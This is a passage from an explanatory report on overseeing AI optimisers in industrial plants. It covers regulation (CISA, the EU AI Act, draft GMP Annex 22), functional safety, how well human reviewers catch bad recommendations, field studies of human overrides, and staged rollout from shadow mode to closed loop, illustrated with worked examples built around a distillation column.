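CISA also tells plants to set thresholds for returning to non-AI operation, for example when outputs fall below performance or safety limits, but it does not say how to choose them. For the column, suppose the laboratory tests three samples a day and its results normally differ from the model's predictions with a standard deviation of 0.02 points. The plant could return the steam to 10.0 tonnes whenever a sample is more than 0.05 points worse than predicted. Chance alone would trigger a false alarm about once in 160 samples, or every 54 days. If each one loses a day's steam savings, €270, false alarms would cost about €5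 a day.

Waiting for a second bad sample would remove nearly all the false alarms. But in a real fault, the column could make unsaleable product for another eight hours, costing €8,000. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if real faults occur less than about once in four years. Operators must also practise running the column without the AI, so that the fallback works when it is needed. CISA wants existing safety and emergency procedures to cover how the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

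The guidance firmly holds humans responsible for functional safety (protection against physical harm to people and property), whatever tools they use. It covers much less about whether a recommendation is good, so a plant could follow all the advice and still run its column at the wrong steam flow. Apart from the oil company BP, the named contributors are mostly suppliers of network and security products, and much of the advice concerns attacks, data protection and network design.

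### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but in its 2024 wording its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and most process optimisation probably falls outside that category. An industrial system can become high-risk in two main ways.

An AI system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, such as certain pressure equipment. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

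| System | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| AI that monitors the pressure in a water network to protect the pipes | Yes, and the Act itself mentions monitoring water pressure |
| Demand forecast that a heating company uses to buy fuel | No, because an error normally costs money, not safety |
| AI that controls the fire alarms of a cloud data centre | Yes, also one of the Act's own examples |
| AI that saves energy in the same data centre's cooling | Probably not, if separate equipment prevents overheating |
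| Steam optimiser on a chemical company's column | No, because chemical production is not on the list and the optimiser is not a safety component of an assessed product |

The last answer could change if the company bought a column whose built-in AI also protected it against overpressure. A scheduling optimiser that decides which batch runs first is not high-risk, but one that assigns tasks to workers according to their individual behaviour is high-risk under the Act's rules on employment.

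The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too much, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The company that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose takes on the developer's duties. A water company might do this if it bought a pump optimiser to save electricity and then relied on it to prevent burst pipes.

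The human-oversight duty allows closed-loop operation, because a person does not have to approve every output. However, the person assigned to oversee the system must have the authority to stop it.

These duties do not apply yet, and the EU has postponed them. According to the software company IntuitionLabs, the start date has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products, while most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The law that postponed the duties also made other changes, so a company with a borderline system should check the amended text.

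### Annex 22 for medicines

The draft Annex 22 to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice would be much stricter within its field. Inspectors use these guidelines to judge whether a medicine factory meets its legal obligations. The draft covers trained models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. This would normally include an AI system that sets the temperature of a drug reaction.

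In such uses, the draft allows only models that stay fixed during operation and always give the same output for the same input. This excludes language models and seems to exclude models that keep learning in use. That is a problem for process optimisation, because processes drift and a fixed model gradually becomes less accurate. Under the draft, the company would have to monitor the model's performance and the drift in its inputs, then retrain and retest it under change control.

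The draft allows human review to replace some testing. A company that tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision must describe that person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency, as it would for any other manual process. It must also keep records, and in critical cases a person may have to review every output. Bhandari considers this the harder part, because in his experience most companies have far more practice testing software than showing that people review consistently. Under the draft, companies should also consider having the model return "undecided" instead of a guess when its confidence is very low.

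The annex is not yet in force. Bhandari reports that the consultation ended in October 2025 with about 1,300 comments, and that the text was still a draft on 4 November 2026. Under a work plan described in *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, the final text is due to go to the European Commission by the end of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027 as the publication date.

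The exclusions may change. EMA says the comments suggested support for allowing generative AI, and it used the summer workshop to ask experts how the annex could accommodate models that adapt or give varying outputs. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of technical safeguards and human oversight would be enough. A company planning a system now can safely prepare for the parts on intended use, test data and change control, which resemble good practice elsewhere, but it would be risky to assume either that the ban will stay or that it will be removed.

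### Functional-safety standards

Functional-safety standards set out how to design equipment that prevents accidents, such as the column's automatic steam cut-off. Little in them deals specifically with AI so far. A technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes properties, risks and methods for three ways of combining the two:

- AI inside a safety function, for example a learned model that decides when to cut off the steam.
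- A conventional safety function that guards equipment under AI control, for example a pressure switch that cuts off the steam whatever the optimiser wants.
- AI as a design tool, for example a language model that drafts the logic of the cut-off for engineers to check.

ISO/IEC is developing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, on functional safety and AI systems. The first part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, covers requirements and entered the work programme in May 2024. The second part will give guidance on methods and system designs, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. The third part, on examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A technical specification is not law either, though contracts and regulators can refer to it.

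The pressure switch is the usual arrangement for process optimisation, because it lets the plant rely on established standards and keeps the AI outside the safety function. The AI can still affect safety. Suppose the column's pressure reaches the cut-off point once in ten years, and the cut-off fails 1 time in 100. An accident is then likely about once in 1,000 years. If an optimiser seeking more output runs the column closer to its pressure limit, and the pressure reaches the cut-off point once a year, an accident is likely about once in 100 years. The risk is ten times higher, even though the safety system is unchanged and every recommendation was within its limits. The safety engineer should therefore review the operating range before the AI uses it, and count afterwards how often the cut-off acts.

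## How human sign-off works and how well reviewers do it

In advisory mode, a recommendation that has passed the automatic checks still needs a person's decision. Companies often rely on that person to catch whatever the software missed, and the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Researchers have measured how well people correct computer advice, but mostly in retail, supply chains and public services, so their numbers carry over to a control room only roughly. (This section's figures for the column and the other small examples are again invented.)

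### One sign-off on the column

At 10:00 the column is using 10.0 tonnes of steam an hour. The optimiser, which now has the correct slope of 0.40, recommends 9.625. The shift engineer's screen should show something like this:

| On the screen | Value |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Steam from 10.0 to 9.625 tonnes an hour |
| Expected gain | €11.25 an hour |
| Predicted impurity | 0.45%, with a 90% interval from 0.42% to 0.48% |
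| Limits | Impurity 0.50%, steam 9.5 to 10.5 tonnes an hour |
| Chance of unsaleable product | 0.3% |
| If nothing changes | Impurity stays at 0.30%, and the plant keeps paying for the extra steam |
| Evidence | Analyser agreed with the laboratory at 06:00, feed unchanged since yesterday |
| Answer needed by | 10:30 |

An hour of bad product costs €1,000, so a 0.3% chance of it has an expected cost of about €3 an hour, well below the saving. The row on what happens if nothing changes shows the engineer that a rejection would cost very little here, so even a small doubt about the analyser is reason enough to reject. If a harder feed were about to push the product out of specification, rejecting could be the more expensive mistake.

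The engineer has four choices:

- Accept the 9.625.
- Change it. If the feed will switch at noon, the engineer might enter 9.8, which should give an impurity of 0.38%.
- Reject it, for example because a technician is recalibrating the analyser.
- Escalate it. If a temperature near the top of the column is inconsistent with the analyser and the engineer does not know why, a process engineer should look at it.

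When an engineer types in a value to replace the AI's recommendation, the software should apply the same range, rate and simulation checks to it as it did to the original, because people can misplace decimal points.

The plant also has to decide beforehand what happens if nobody answers by 10:30. A recommendation to cut steam should lapse, but that rule would be wrong for some other changes. Suppose the column is already running at 9.625 tonnes when a harder feed arrives that adds 0.10 points of impurity. The system recommends more steam, but the engineer is busy elsewhere. If the recommendation lapses, the impurity rises to 0.55% and the product can't be sold. It would be better to alert the supervisor after ten minutes and, if there is still no answer, return the steam to 10.0 tonnes, which brings the impurity to 0.40%. Engineers have approved that fallback in advance, so the AI system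 still makes no change without their approval.

The record should contain the recommendation, the model version, the readings behind it, what the screen showed, who decided, what they chose and why. It should also show when the engineer opened the screen and when they decided, because someone who approves a recommendation after two seconds probably hasn't read it. Once the column has settled, software adds the measured impurity next to the prediction. Language-model agents need more detailed records. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) cites a forensic analysis of systems that use a common interface between such agents and their tools. The investigators often could not tell from the production logs which tool an agent had called, or with what inputs.

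### Matching the effort to the consequence

Suppose the control room receives 200 recommendations a day from all its units. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes ten hours of someone's time, and a decision to shut down a unit gets no more attention than a small steam change. The plant can divide the time differently:

| Kind of change | Number a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
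| Small and easy to undo, such as 0.1 tonnes of steam | 160 | 0.5 | 80 |
| Costly to undo, such as a new production schedule | 36 | 5 | 180 |
| Very hard to undo, such as shutting down a unit | 4 | 30 | 120 |

This takes 6 hours and 20 minutes instead of 10 hours, and the four most serious decisions get ten times as much attention as before. The move to closed-loop control is the time to decide whether the 160 small changes need a person's approval at all.

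Changes should be sorted by reversibility as well as size. Reversibility depends on how quickly plant staff would notice an error. An operator can reverse a steam cut in a minute, but not the eight hours of bad product that the column may have made before the next laboratory sample. To catch a slow drift made up of small steps, the software should measure each change from the last setpoint that someone examined properly, not from yesterday's.

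Guerin and colleagues, two of whom work for the mining company Eramet, propose a similar scheme for open-pit mines, where dispatchers direct the trucks and shovels. Their language-model agents have three settings: the agent suggests and the dispatcher decides, the agent acts after explicit approval, or the agent acts alone within a fixed list of reversible actions. The required quality rises with the agent's autonomy. An agent that only suggests has to do better than a dispatcher without help. For the approval setting, Guerin and colleagues want 90% task success, weighted by how critical each task is, and valid intermediate steps in 85% of cases. They argue that below about 85%, the reviewer would have to redo the reasoning.

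Guerin and colleagues chose the 90% and 85% as working values and want a panel of dispatchers and superintendents to set the final ones. They have not yet run a controlled evaluation. They say the figures are consistent with a functional-safety level at which a protective device may fail in 0.1% to 1% of demands, but an agent with 90% success fails in 10% of its tasks, at least ten times as often. At 200 recommendations a day, that would be about 20 failures, though most might be harmless. A separate rule in the proposal allows no harmful actions in safety-critical scenarios. The prototype ran at an Eramet site from April to June 2026. Its software did not yet enforce the safety rules, so protection depended on giving each agent the right setting.

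### What 200 reviews a day achieve

Suppose 1% of the 200 recommendations are harmful. The reviewers catch 70% of those and wrongly reject 5% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 2 | 198 | 200 |
| Rejected | 1.4 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| Approved | 0.6 | 188.1 | 188.7 |

On average, reviewers approve 0.6 harmful recommendations a day, or about 219 a year, and reject 9.9 good ones a day. Only 1.4 of the 11.3 daily rejections, about 12%, are correct, though reviewers still make the correct decision in about 95% of all cases. Most rejections are wrong because harmful recommendations are rare, just as most alarms for rare machine faults are false.

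A low share of correct rejections does not make the review a waste of time. If $p$ is the share of harmful recommendations, $c$ the share of those that reviewers catch and $f$ the share of good ones they wrongly reject, review pays when

$$c\,p\,H > f\,(1-p)\,G + w$$

where $H$ is the cost of a harmful change, $G$ the value of a good one and $w$ the cost of one review. Take a good recommendation to be worth €30 and three minutes of an engineer's time €3. Then $0.007\,H$ has to exceed €4.49, so review pays if a harmful change costs more than about €640. A change that puts the column out of specification for four hours costs €4,000, so on these figures the review is clearly worth having.

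The calculation depends heavily on the 70% catch rate, and few plants will know their own figure. Suppose the reviewers get tired and approve more readily, so they catch only 30% of the harmful recommendations and wrongly reject only 1% of the good ones. Then 1.4 harmful recommendations a day get through, more than twice as many as before. But the share of rejections that are right rises to 23%, and production loses fewer good changes. A manager who tracked only the last two measures would think the review had improved.

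The approval rate is no better a measure. In the original example, the reviewers approve 94% of recommendations. Someone who rejected an average of 11.3 recommendations a day at random would have the same approval rate but catch about 6% of the harmful ones.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. The drug company whose quality team approved every AI classification, including those that should have been high-risk, is probably an example. A heavy workload may make the bias worse. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) cites a study by Snyder and colleagues in which workers relied on algorithms more when they were busier. The paper's own data from the fashion retailer Zara are less clear. When they had more prices to set, managers of Zara's franchise stores showed a weak tendency to follow the system more often, whereas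 managers of Zara's own stores followed it less and fell back on an old rule of thumb. An overloaded reviewer may therefore accept too many recommendations or too few, and a plant has to check which error its own reviewers make.

### When the reviewer and the software miss the same cases

If an automatic check first stops 80% of the harmful recommendations, 0.4 a day remain. If the reviewers catch 70% of those, 0.12 a day reach the plant, or about 44 a year.

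This assumes that harmful recommendations the software check misses are no harder for a person to spot than others. In the worst case, reviewers also miss every one of them, and all 0.4 a day get through, or 146 a year. Testing the reviewers separately would not reveal the problem, because they would still catch 70% of harmful recommendations when working without the check.

This would happen with the column's faulty slope if the simulation and the screen used the optimiser's own model, because everything the engineer saw would then confirm the cut to 9.25 tonnes. CISA advises training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. On the column, the most useful check would be to compare how far the last steam cut raised the impurity with the predicted rise.

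A good automatic check also makes the reviewer's job more monotonous. If only 0.4 harmful recommendations a day remain among about 198, a reviewer working one of three daily shifts will see one every seven or eight shifts. Even if the reviewer stays as alert as before, fewer than 3% of rejections will be right, and most people would probably conclude that objecting is pointless. The 70% figure should therefore be measured with the automatic check in place.

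### When people know something the model does not

An override can help when the person has relevant information that the model lacks. The best evidence is a randomised trial at a US car parts retailer, described in Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020). According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer had a tool that recommended removing poorly selling products from each store, and buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some randomly chosen stores and ignored them in others, across more than 30,000 products.

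The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for products that were new to the market. The net effect was negative because most car parts are mature or in decline, and the tool did better on those.

New products have no sales history for a model to learn from, but the buyers could ask their suppliers about them. Dealerships supply parts for cars under warranty and order them directly from the makers, so the makers know which parts are failing before independent shops see any demand. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers exchange such information all the time. The trial compared following every override with following none. Its results suggest following overrides only on new products, but the trial did not test that policy.

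A shift engineer has similar knowledge about a plant. The engineer may know that the next feed delivery comes from a different supplier, or that a contractor will be working near the pump at two o'clock. A model trained on sensor records has no access to this information.

The largest study of forecast adjustments also found that people helped on average, but much less reliably. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four companies where planners could change the forecasts their software produced. The changes improved average accuracy in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often did harm, and downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones.

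An earlier working paper from the project, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), has a more detailed breakdown, though its figures may differ from the final ones. Planners at the three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts. Planners at the fourth company, a retailer, changed 8% of weekly forecasts in one product group and 14% in another. The table shows the median percentage error for the forecasts that planners changed, and how often the changes were in the right direction.

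| | Software forecast | After adjustment | Repeating the last value | Right direction, smaller half of adjustments | Right direction, larger half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% | 17.6% | 25.8% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% | 15.7% | 25.2% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% | 43.2% | 20.9% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% | 20.9% | 14.7% | 77% | 82% |

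Planners probably make large adjustments when they have relevant information, such as news of a big promotion, and small ones when they merely dislike the look of the forecast. The retailer's smaller upward adjustments made forecasts worse more often than they improved them.

The last row also shows why adjustments need a baseline for comparison. The retailer's downward adjustments cut the median error from 25.0% to 20.9%, but simply repeating last week's sales would have cut it to 14.7%. The planners may only have been correcting a poor software forecast, which a better forecasting method would have done at lower cost than a meeting.

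### Habit, incentives and optimism

At all four companies, planners raised forecasts too readily. Some of this may have been deliberate, because planners who fear running out of stock have a reason to forecast high. But the planners said they were aiming for accuracy, and a company that wants extra stock should add it when it sets the order, where everyone can see it. Timing alone doesn't explain the errors either. If a planner had expected the right change a month too early, the next month's adjustment should usually have been right. At the manufacturers, 43% of the upward adjustments that followed a mistake in direction were also wrong.

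The Zara study is about managers' pricing habits. Before 2008, Zara's country managers followed a simple rule in clearance sales, marking down a group of clothes if it would not sell out by the end of the sale. They also liked to merge price groups so that they had fewer decisions to make. A new system recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue, which sometimes meant leaving clothes unsold. It raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a two-country pilot. Zara then introduced it elsewhere but let managers overrule it.

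In the winter sale of 2010, managers of Zara's own stores followed 61.0% of the recommendations and franchise managers followed 46.4%. Managers very often cut prices that the system had recommended leaving alone. The median recommended markdown was zero, while managers' median markdown was 19.9%. In Zara's own stores, each extra week the stock would take to sell out made a deviation 2.3% more likely and 10.8% larger, as one would expect if managers were still using the old rule. Better incentives would not have solved this, because Zara already paid its managers in proportion to revenue.

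The study measures how often managers followed the system, not how good their decisions were, so some of the 39% of deviations in own stores may have been correct. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also point out that they cannot tell whether a manager who accepted a price was persuaded by the recommendation or already had that price in mind. Approvals in a control room are ambiguous in the same way.

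Elsewhere, incentives do affect how people override models. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports on managers who could overrule a model's advice on what to stock. They reduced the stock in only 7% of their overrides for the company's own stores, but in 37% for independent stores, whose owners preferred to hold less. These reductions often left out products that would probably have sold. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (2010) examined a supermarket chain for the same problem, a conflict between a store manager's goals and the cost that the ordering system minimises. In a plant, an operator who is blamed for bad product but gets no credit for saving steam has a strong incentive to reject steam cuts.

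In other field studies, overrides brought little benefit. In a pilot described in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (2024), two algorithms predicted substantially better than an inspections department had before, but the department's decisions did not improve. Inspectors often overrode the algorithms, partly to serve the organisation's other goals, but this did not produce better results. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none.

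Averages can also hide large differences between reviewers. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025) studied US judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on bail. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm, and most were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. Bail decisions are very different from process control, but the finding is a good reason to score a plant's reviewers individually before giving them all the same authority.

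A plant can learn which overrides are based on knowledge and which on habit by requiring a reason for each one and comparing the results by reason. This is simple for forecasts, because the plant can compare both the model's forecast and the planner's with actual demand. If adjustments marked "customer closed for maintenance" improved the forecast in 80% of cases and those marked "looks too low" did so in 45%, the plant should keep the first kind and give the forecasting model the customers' maintenance dates.

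Overrides of recommended actions are harder to judge than overrides of forecasts, because nobody sees what the rejected setpoint would have done. Kesavan and Kushwaha addressed this by ignoring a random share of the overrides. In a similar pricing experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues blocked some of the price changes that people proposed. A plant could do this when both the recommended value and the engineer's value are harmless. If the optimiser recommends 9.8 tonnes of steam and the engineer prefers 9.9, the software could choose between them at random and record the resulting steam use and impurity. It should never overrule an engineer who objects on safety grounds.

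### Are a person and a model better than either alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest summary of the laboratory evidence, is not encouraging. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, each of which measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in sign-off.

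They measured differences with Hedges' $g$, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
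| The same, where people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

On average, people with AI advice did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was stronger alone. The last two rows explain much of this. In one experiment, the AI recognised fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, and together they reached 69%. When the same researchers used the same set-up for identifying birds, the AI again reached 73%, but people reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

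Plants usually buy an optimiser for tasks that it does better than the operators. For those tasks, human sign-off is likely to make decisions worse on average.

Still, most of the experiments used measures such as accuracy, which count every error equally, and that may not be the right way to judge review. In the example with 200 recommendations, review reduces the share of correct decisions from 99% to about 95% but saves money, because the errors it removes cost much more than the ones it adds. The experiments also varied a great deal, and their participants were often students or online workers, with little of the local knowledge that helped the car-parts buyers.

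### Does sign-off only move the blame?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that people cannot provide the oversight that rules for government algorithms require of them. He says these rules therefore create a false sense of security and let the organisations that build and use the algorithms avoid responsibility for harm. The same could happen in a plant where one engineer approves 190 recommendations a day. The engineer could not examine them all properly, but the company could still cite the engineer's approval when one went wrong.

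Much of the evidence above supports Green. Reviewers often do no better than chance, they follow habits, and they cannot find an error in the model if they see only its prediction. Requiring sign-off also makes it tempting to release a weaker model, on the assumption that someone will check its output.

There are also good arguments for human review. People sometimes know things that no sensor records, and this knowledge was very valuable in the car-parts trial. They also notice absurd results that nobody thought to write a rule against. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention pricing software that followed competitors' prices until a textbook cost $23 million, and an error that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who looked at the prices would have caught either problem, though a simple range check would have too. CISA adds that taking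 part in decisions keeps operators in practice, which matters in an emergency.

The objection is strongest where nobody has measured how many harmful recommendations the reviewers catch. If a plant knows that its reviewers catch 70% of them under normal working conditions, sign-off is a real but weak safeguard, because it fails 30 times in 100, compared with once in 100 for the column's steam cut-off in the earlier example. If the plant does not know the figure, it should assume in its risk calculations that sign-off catches nothing, and show that the other safeguards are enough on their own. This would also remove the temptation to release a poor model.

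### Explanations and better displays

Having the AI explain its recommendations may not improve review, although it is the usual proposal. CISA recommends that operators ask for clear documentation of how the system reached its output, but says it is an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial plants. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and suggest that researchers spend less effort on them. For the column's faulty recommendation, the AI might truthfully explain that impurity was low and steam expensive, which would make the recommendation more convincing without revealing that the slope was wrong.

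Small changes to the display can affect behaviour, though. Zara first showed managers the revenue figure that its system was maximising, but this had no significant effect on how often they followed the recommendations. It then added a reference value that showed whether the figure was good or bad. After both changes, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often than the original 46.4%. According to UCLA Anderson Review, managers of Zara's own stores, who had already begun to pay attention to the revenue figure, followed them slightly more often. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that revenue also rose.

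But these changes were meant to make people agree with a good system, and a control room also needs a display that helps them reject bad recommendations. The best thing to show is probably the model's record on similar changes, for example that impurity rose by twice the predicted amount after the last five steam cuts. An engineer can act on that without understanding the model.

### Asking for a judgement first

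Another remedy is to have reviewers write down their own estimate before they see the recommendation. On the column, the engineer could first enter the impurity they expect at 9.25 tonnes of steam. An engineer who remembers earlier cuts might enter 0.55%. The screen then shows the model's 0.45%, and because the gap is larger than, say, 0.05 points, the software requires a second look before anyone can approve. If the engineer had seen the 0.45% first, they could easily have found it plausible.

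The plant can also tell from the record whether reviewers change their minds when they see the recommendation, and whether they are right to. However, making 200 estimates a day at two minutes each takes almost seven hours, and tired reviewers would soon type in whatever the model usually recommends. It makes more sense to ask for estimates only for the 40 or so larger changes. The method also depends on having reviewers who can make a reasonable estimate, because someone who has never run the column without the optimiser would only be guessing.

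### Seeded test cases

A plant can measure its reviewers' catch rate by mixing recommendations it knows to be bad into the ones they review. It cannot calculate the rate from ordinary records, because it does not know about every harmful recommendation they approved. Vyas and Mercangöz also tested their automatic gates with recommendations they knew to be bad.

Suppose the plant adds two such cases a day for 30 days and the reviewers reject 42 of the 60. The estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 82%. This estimate is precise enough to distinguish a useful review from a token one, but estimates for individual engineers are much less precise. If each of five engineers sees 12 cases and one catches eight, that engineer's true rate could be anything from 35% to 90%, so comparing engineers takes many months.

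The bad recommendations used to test reviewers should resemble those that get past the software, such as one based on an analyser that has drifted by 0.05 points. A setpoint of 925 tonnes would not test the reviewer, because the range check would have stopped it. The software must keep test cases from reaching the controllers even if someone approves them, and it should suspend the tests whenever the plant is in trouble. Operators should know that the tests exist, or they will feel tricked and stop trusting the screen.

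Test cases may also help reviewers stay alert, because they raise the number of harmful recommendations reviewers see from two a day to four. They could equally lead reviewers to dismiss a real problem as another test, so the plant should watch for that.

### Limits on overrides

A cap on how far a person may depart from the recommendation makes sense for setpoints, because the approved operating range should bind people and software alike. For forecasts, the evidence from Fildes and colleagues suggests that a minimum size for adjustments would work better than a cap, because large adjustments tended to help and small ones often did harm. If the demand forecast is 480 tonnes, a planner could not change it to 490 but could change it to 560 with a written reason. Upward adjustments might need stronger evidence than downward ones. Each company has to find its own threshold, since half of the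 manufacturers' upward adjustments were larger than 20%.

A minimum size for adjustments might lead planners to ignore the forecast altogether. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite laboratory work by Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can make small changes to its output. It could therefore be worth allowing some harmless small adjustments.

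A company can also limit the number of overrides instead of their size. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) treats overrides as a budget that a decision-maker has to spread over time, and examines records from a homelessness service. Overrides there were more common at the start of the working week and rare at weekends, when intake was effectively closed. They also varied with short-term openings in scarce housing. This pattern is consistent with staff saving their overrides for when they could make a difference. A budget might discourage planners from adjusting 92% of their forecasts, as those at one of the manufacturers did. It would be dangerous to apply the budget to safety objections, because an engineer who has used up the week's overrides must still be able to reject a bad change.

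### Fewer decisions and a better division of work

Sending reviewers fewer recommendations may be the most reliable improvement. If the noise test described earlier removed 120 trivial but harmless recommendations from the 200, reviewers could spend seven and a half minutes on each of the remaining 80 in the same ten hours. Even if their skill stayed the same, they would wrongly reject 3.9 good recommendations a day instead of 9.9, and 26% of their rejections would be right instead of 12%.

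A plant can also divide the work so that people contribute what they know before the calculation instead of correcting it afterwards. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task. On average, the combination did better than either people or AI alone ($g = 0.22$), but with so few experiments the difference could be due to chance. For the car-parts retailer, George Mason University suggests that buyers could choose which products to sell and the algorithm could then decide how to distribute them among the stores.

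On the column, the engineer would record at the start of the shift that the feed will switch at noon and that the analyser is out of service until eleven. The optimiser would then account for both facts in its plan. Otherwise, the engineer and the colleague who takes over at two o'clock would have to remember them each time a recommendation appears.

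## From trial running to live use

A shift engineer can judge whether today's recommendation looks sensible, but not how much steam the system will save over a year, or whether it will still be reliable when the column has aged. Plants find this out by giving an AI system more authority in stages and measuring the results. (This section's figures for the column and the other small examples are again invented.)

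### The four stages

| Stage | On the column | Evidence needed to move on | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The optimiser calculates a steam setpoint every hour and nobody acts on it | Data arrive on time, recommendations stay within limits, predictions match the measurements | What the column would have done if someone had followed the advice |
| Advisory mode | The shift engineer decides on each recommendation | A measured saving, with the product still in specification | How the system behaves when nobody filters its advice |
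| Closed loop, narrow limits | Software moves the steam between 9.8 and 10.2 tonnes an hour | The saving continues, the limits hold, and the return to conventional control works in practice | How the column responds outside those limits |
| Closed loop, wider limits | Software moves the steam between 9.5 and 10.5 tonnes an hour | Continued monitoring, since no further stage follows | Rare faults and slow wear, until years have passed |

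Not all companies use this sequence. *LC-Opt* (2025), which introduces a simulator for liquid cooling in data centres, describes a plan to train the AI in simulation, test it on a small physical cooling rig, run it in shadow mode, and then let it control a non-critical part of a data centre under supervision. The plan has no advisory mode, which may be reasonable for equipment that needs new settings too often for anyone to approve each one. The added rig test is useful because it shows how real equipment responds before the AI is connected to a working data centre.

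A system can also move back a stage. After a major retraining, for example, the column's optimiser might spend two weeks in shadow mode before it controls the steam again.

### What shadow mode can test

Shadow mode is good at finding practical faults, such as late data, wrong units and recommendations that change erratically. Suppose the optimiser makes 720 hourly recommendations in 30 days and none of them breaks a limit. If each recommendation independently has the same probability $p$ of breaking a limit, the chance that $n$ recommendations are all clean is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. The engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/720, or 0.4%, which still allows up to three bad recommendations a month. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean recommendations, or 125 days.

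This test would not reveal the column model's faulty slope, because nobody acts on the advice and the steam stays at 10.0 tonnes, where the model's predictions are correct. The model could be right every hour for a year and still be wrong about the effect of the first steam cut. *LC-Opt* says that shadow mode lets operators "verify performance on real-world data without any risk", but it can verify only the AI's predictions and choices, not the effects of acting on them.

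Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) met the same problem on real equipment in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They built a system that learns from the results of its own actions and used it to run the chillers, pumps and cooling towers of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Early versions of its model predicted energy use well, but the predictions did not depend on the equipment settings, because the old rule-based controller had nearly always used the same ones.

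Their remedy was a set of cause-and-effect tests. Each test takes a recorded moment, changes one setting and compares the predicted change in energy use with the change engineers expect. In one test, the chillers' target temperature moves half a degree Fahrenheit up or down from 42 °F. The software averages the error for each relationship, divides it by a typical size, and then averages the results across all relationships. The column's faulty model would do badly on this kind of test because it predicts only half the expected effect of a steam cut.

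This combined score became the main criterion for releasing a new model, and Luo and colleagues sometimes accepted larger prediction errors to improve it. But the tests are only reliable if the expected values are right. Luo and colleagues took these values partly from the plant's records, choosing periods with similar conditions, so a hidden influence in the records could distort both the model and the test. A step test on the real process gives stronger evidence, and a plant can run one before leaving shadow mode.

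### Comparing before and after

Once people start following the advice, the plant can measure how much steam it saves. Comparing steam use before and after the system arrived can be misleading, because other conditions may have changed too. Suppose the column averaged 10.0 tonnes an hour in the winter before and 9.4 in the summer after, a fall of 6%. The column loses less heat in warm weather, and a technician cleaned a heat exchanger in spring. If those two changes account for four percentage points, the AI saved only 2%. Companies also often buy an optimiser after a bad few months, when some improvement would probably have followed anyway.

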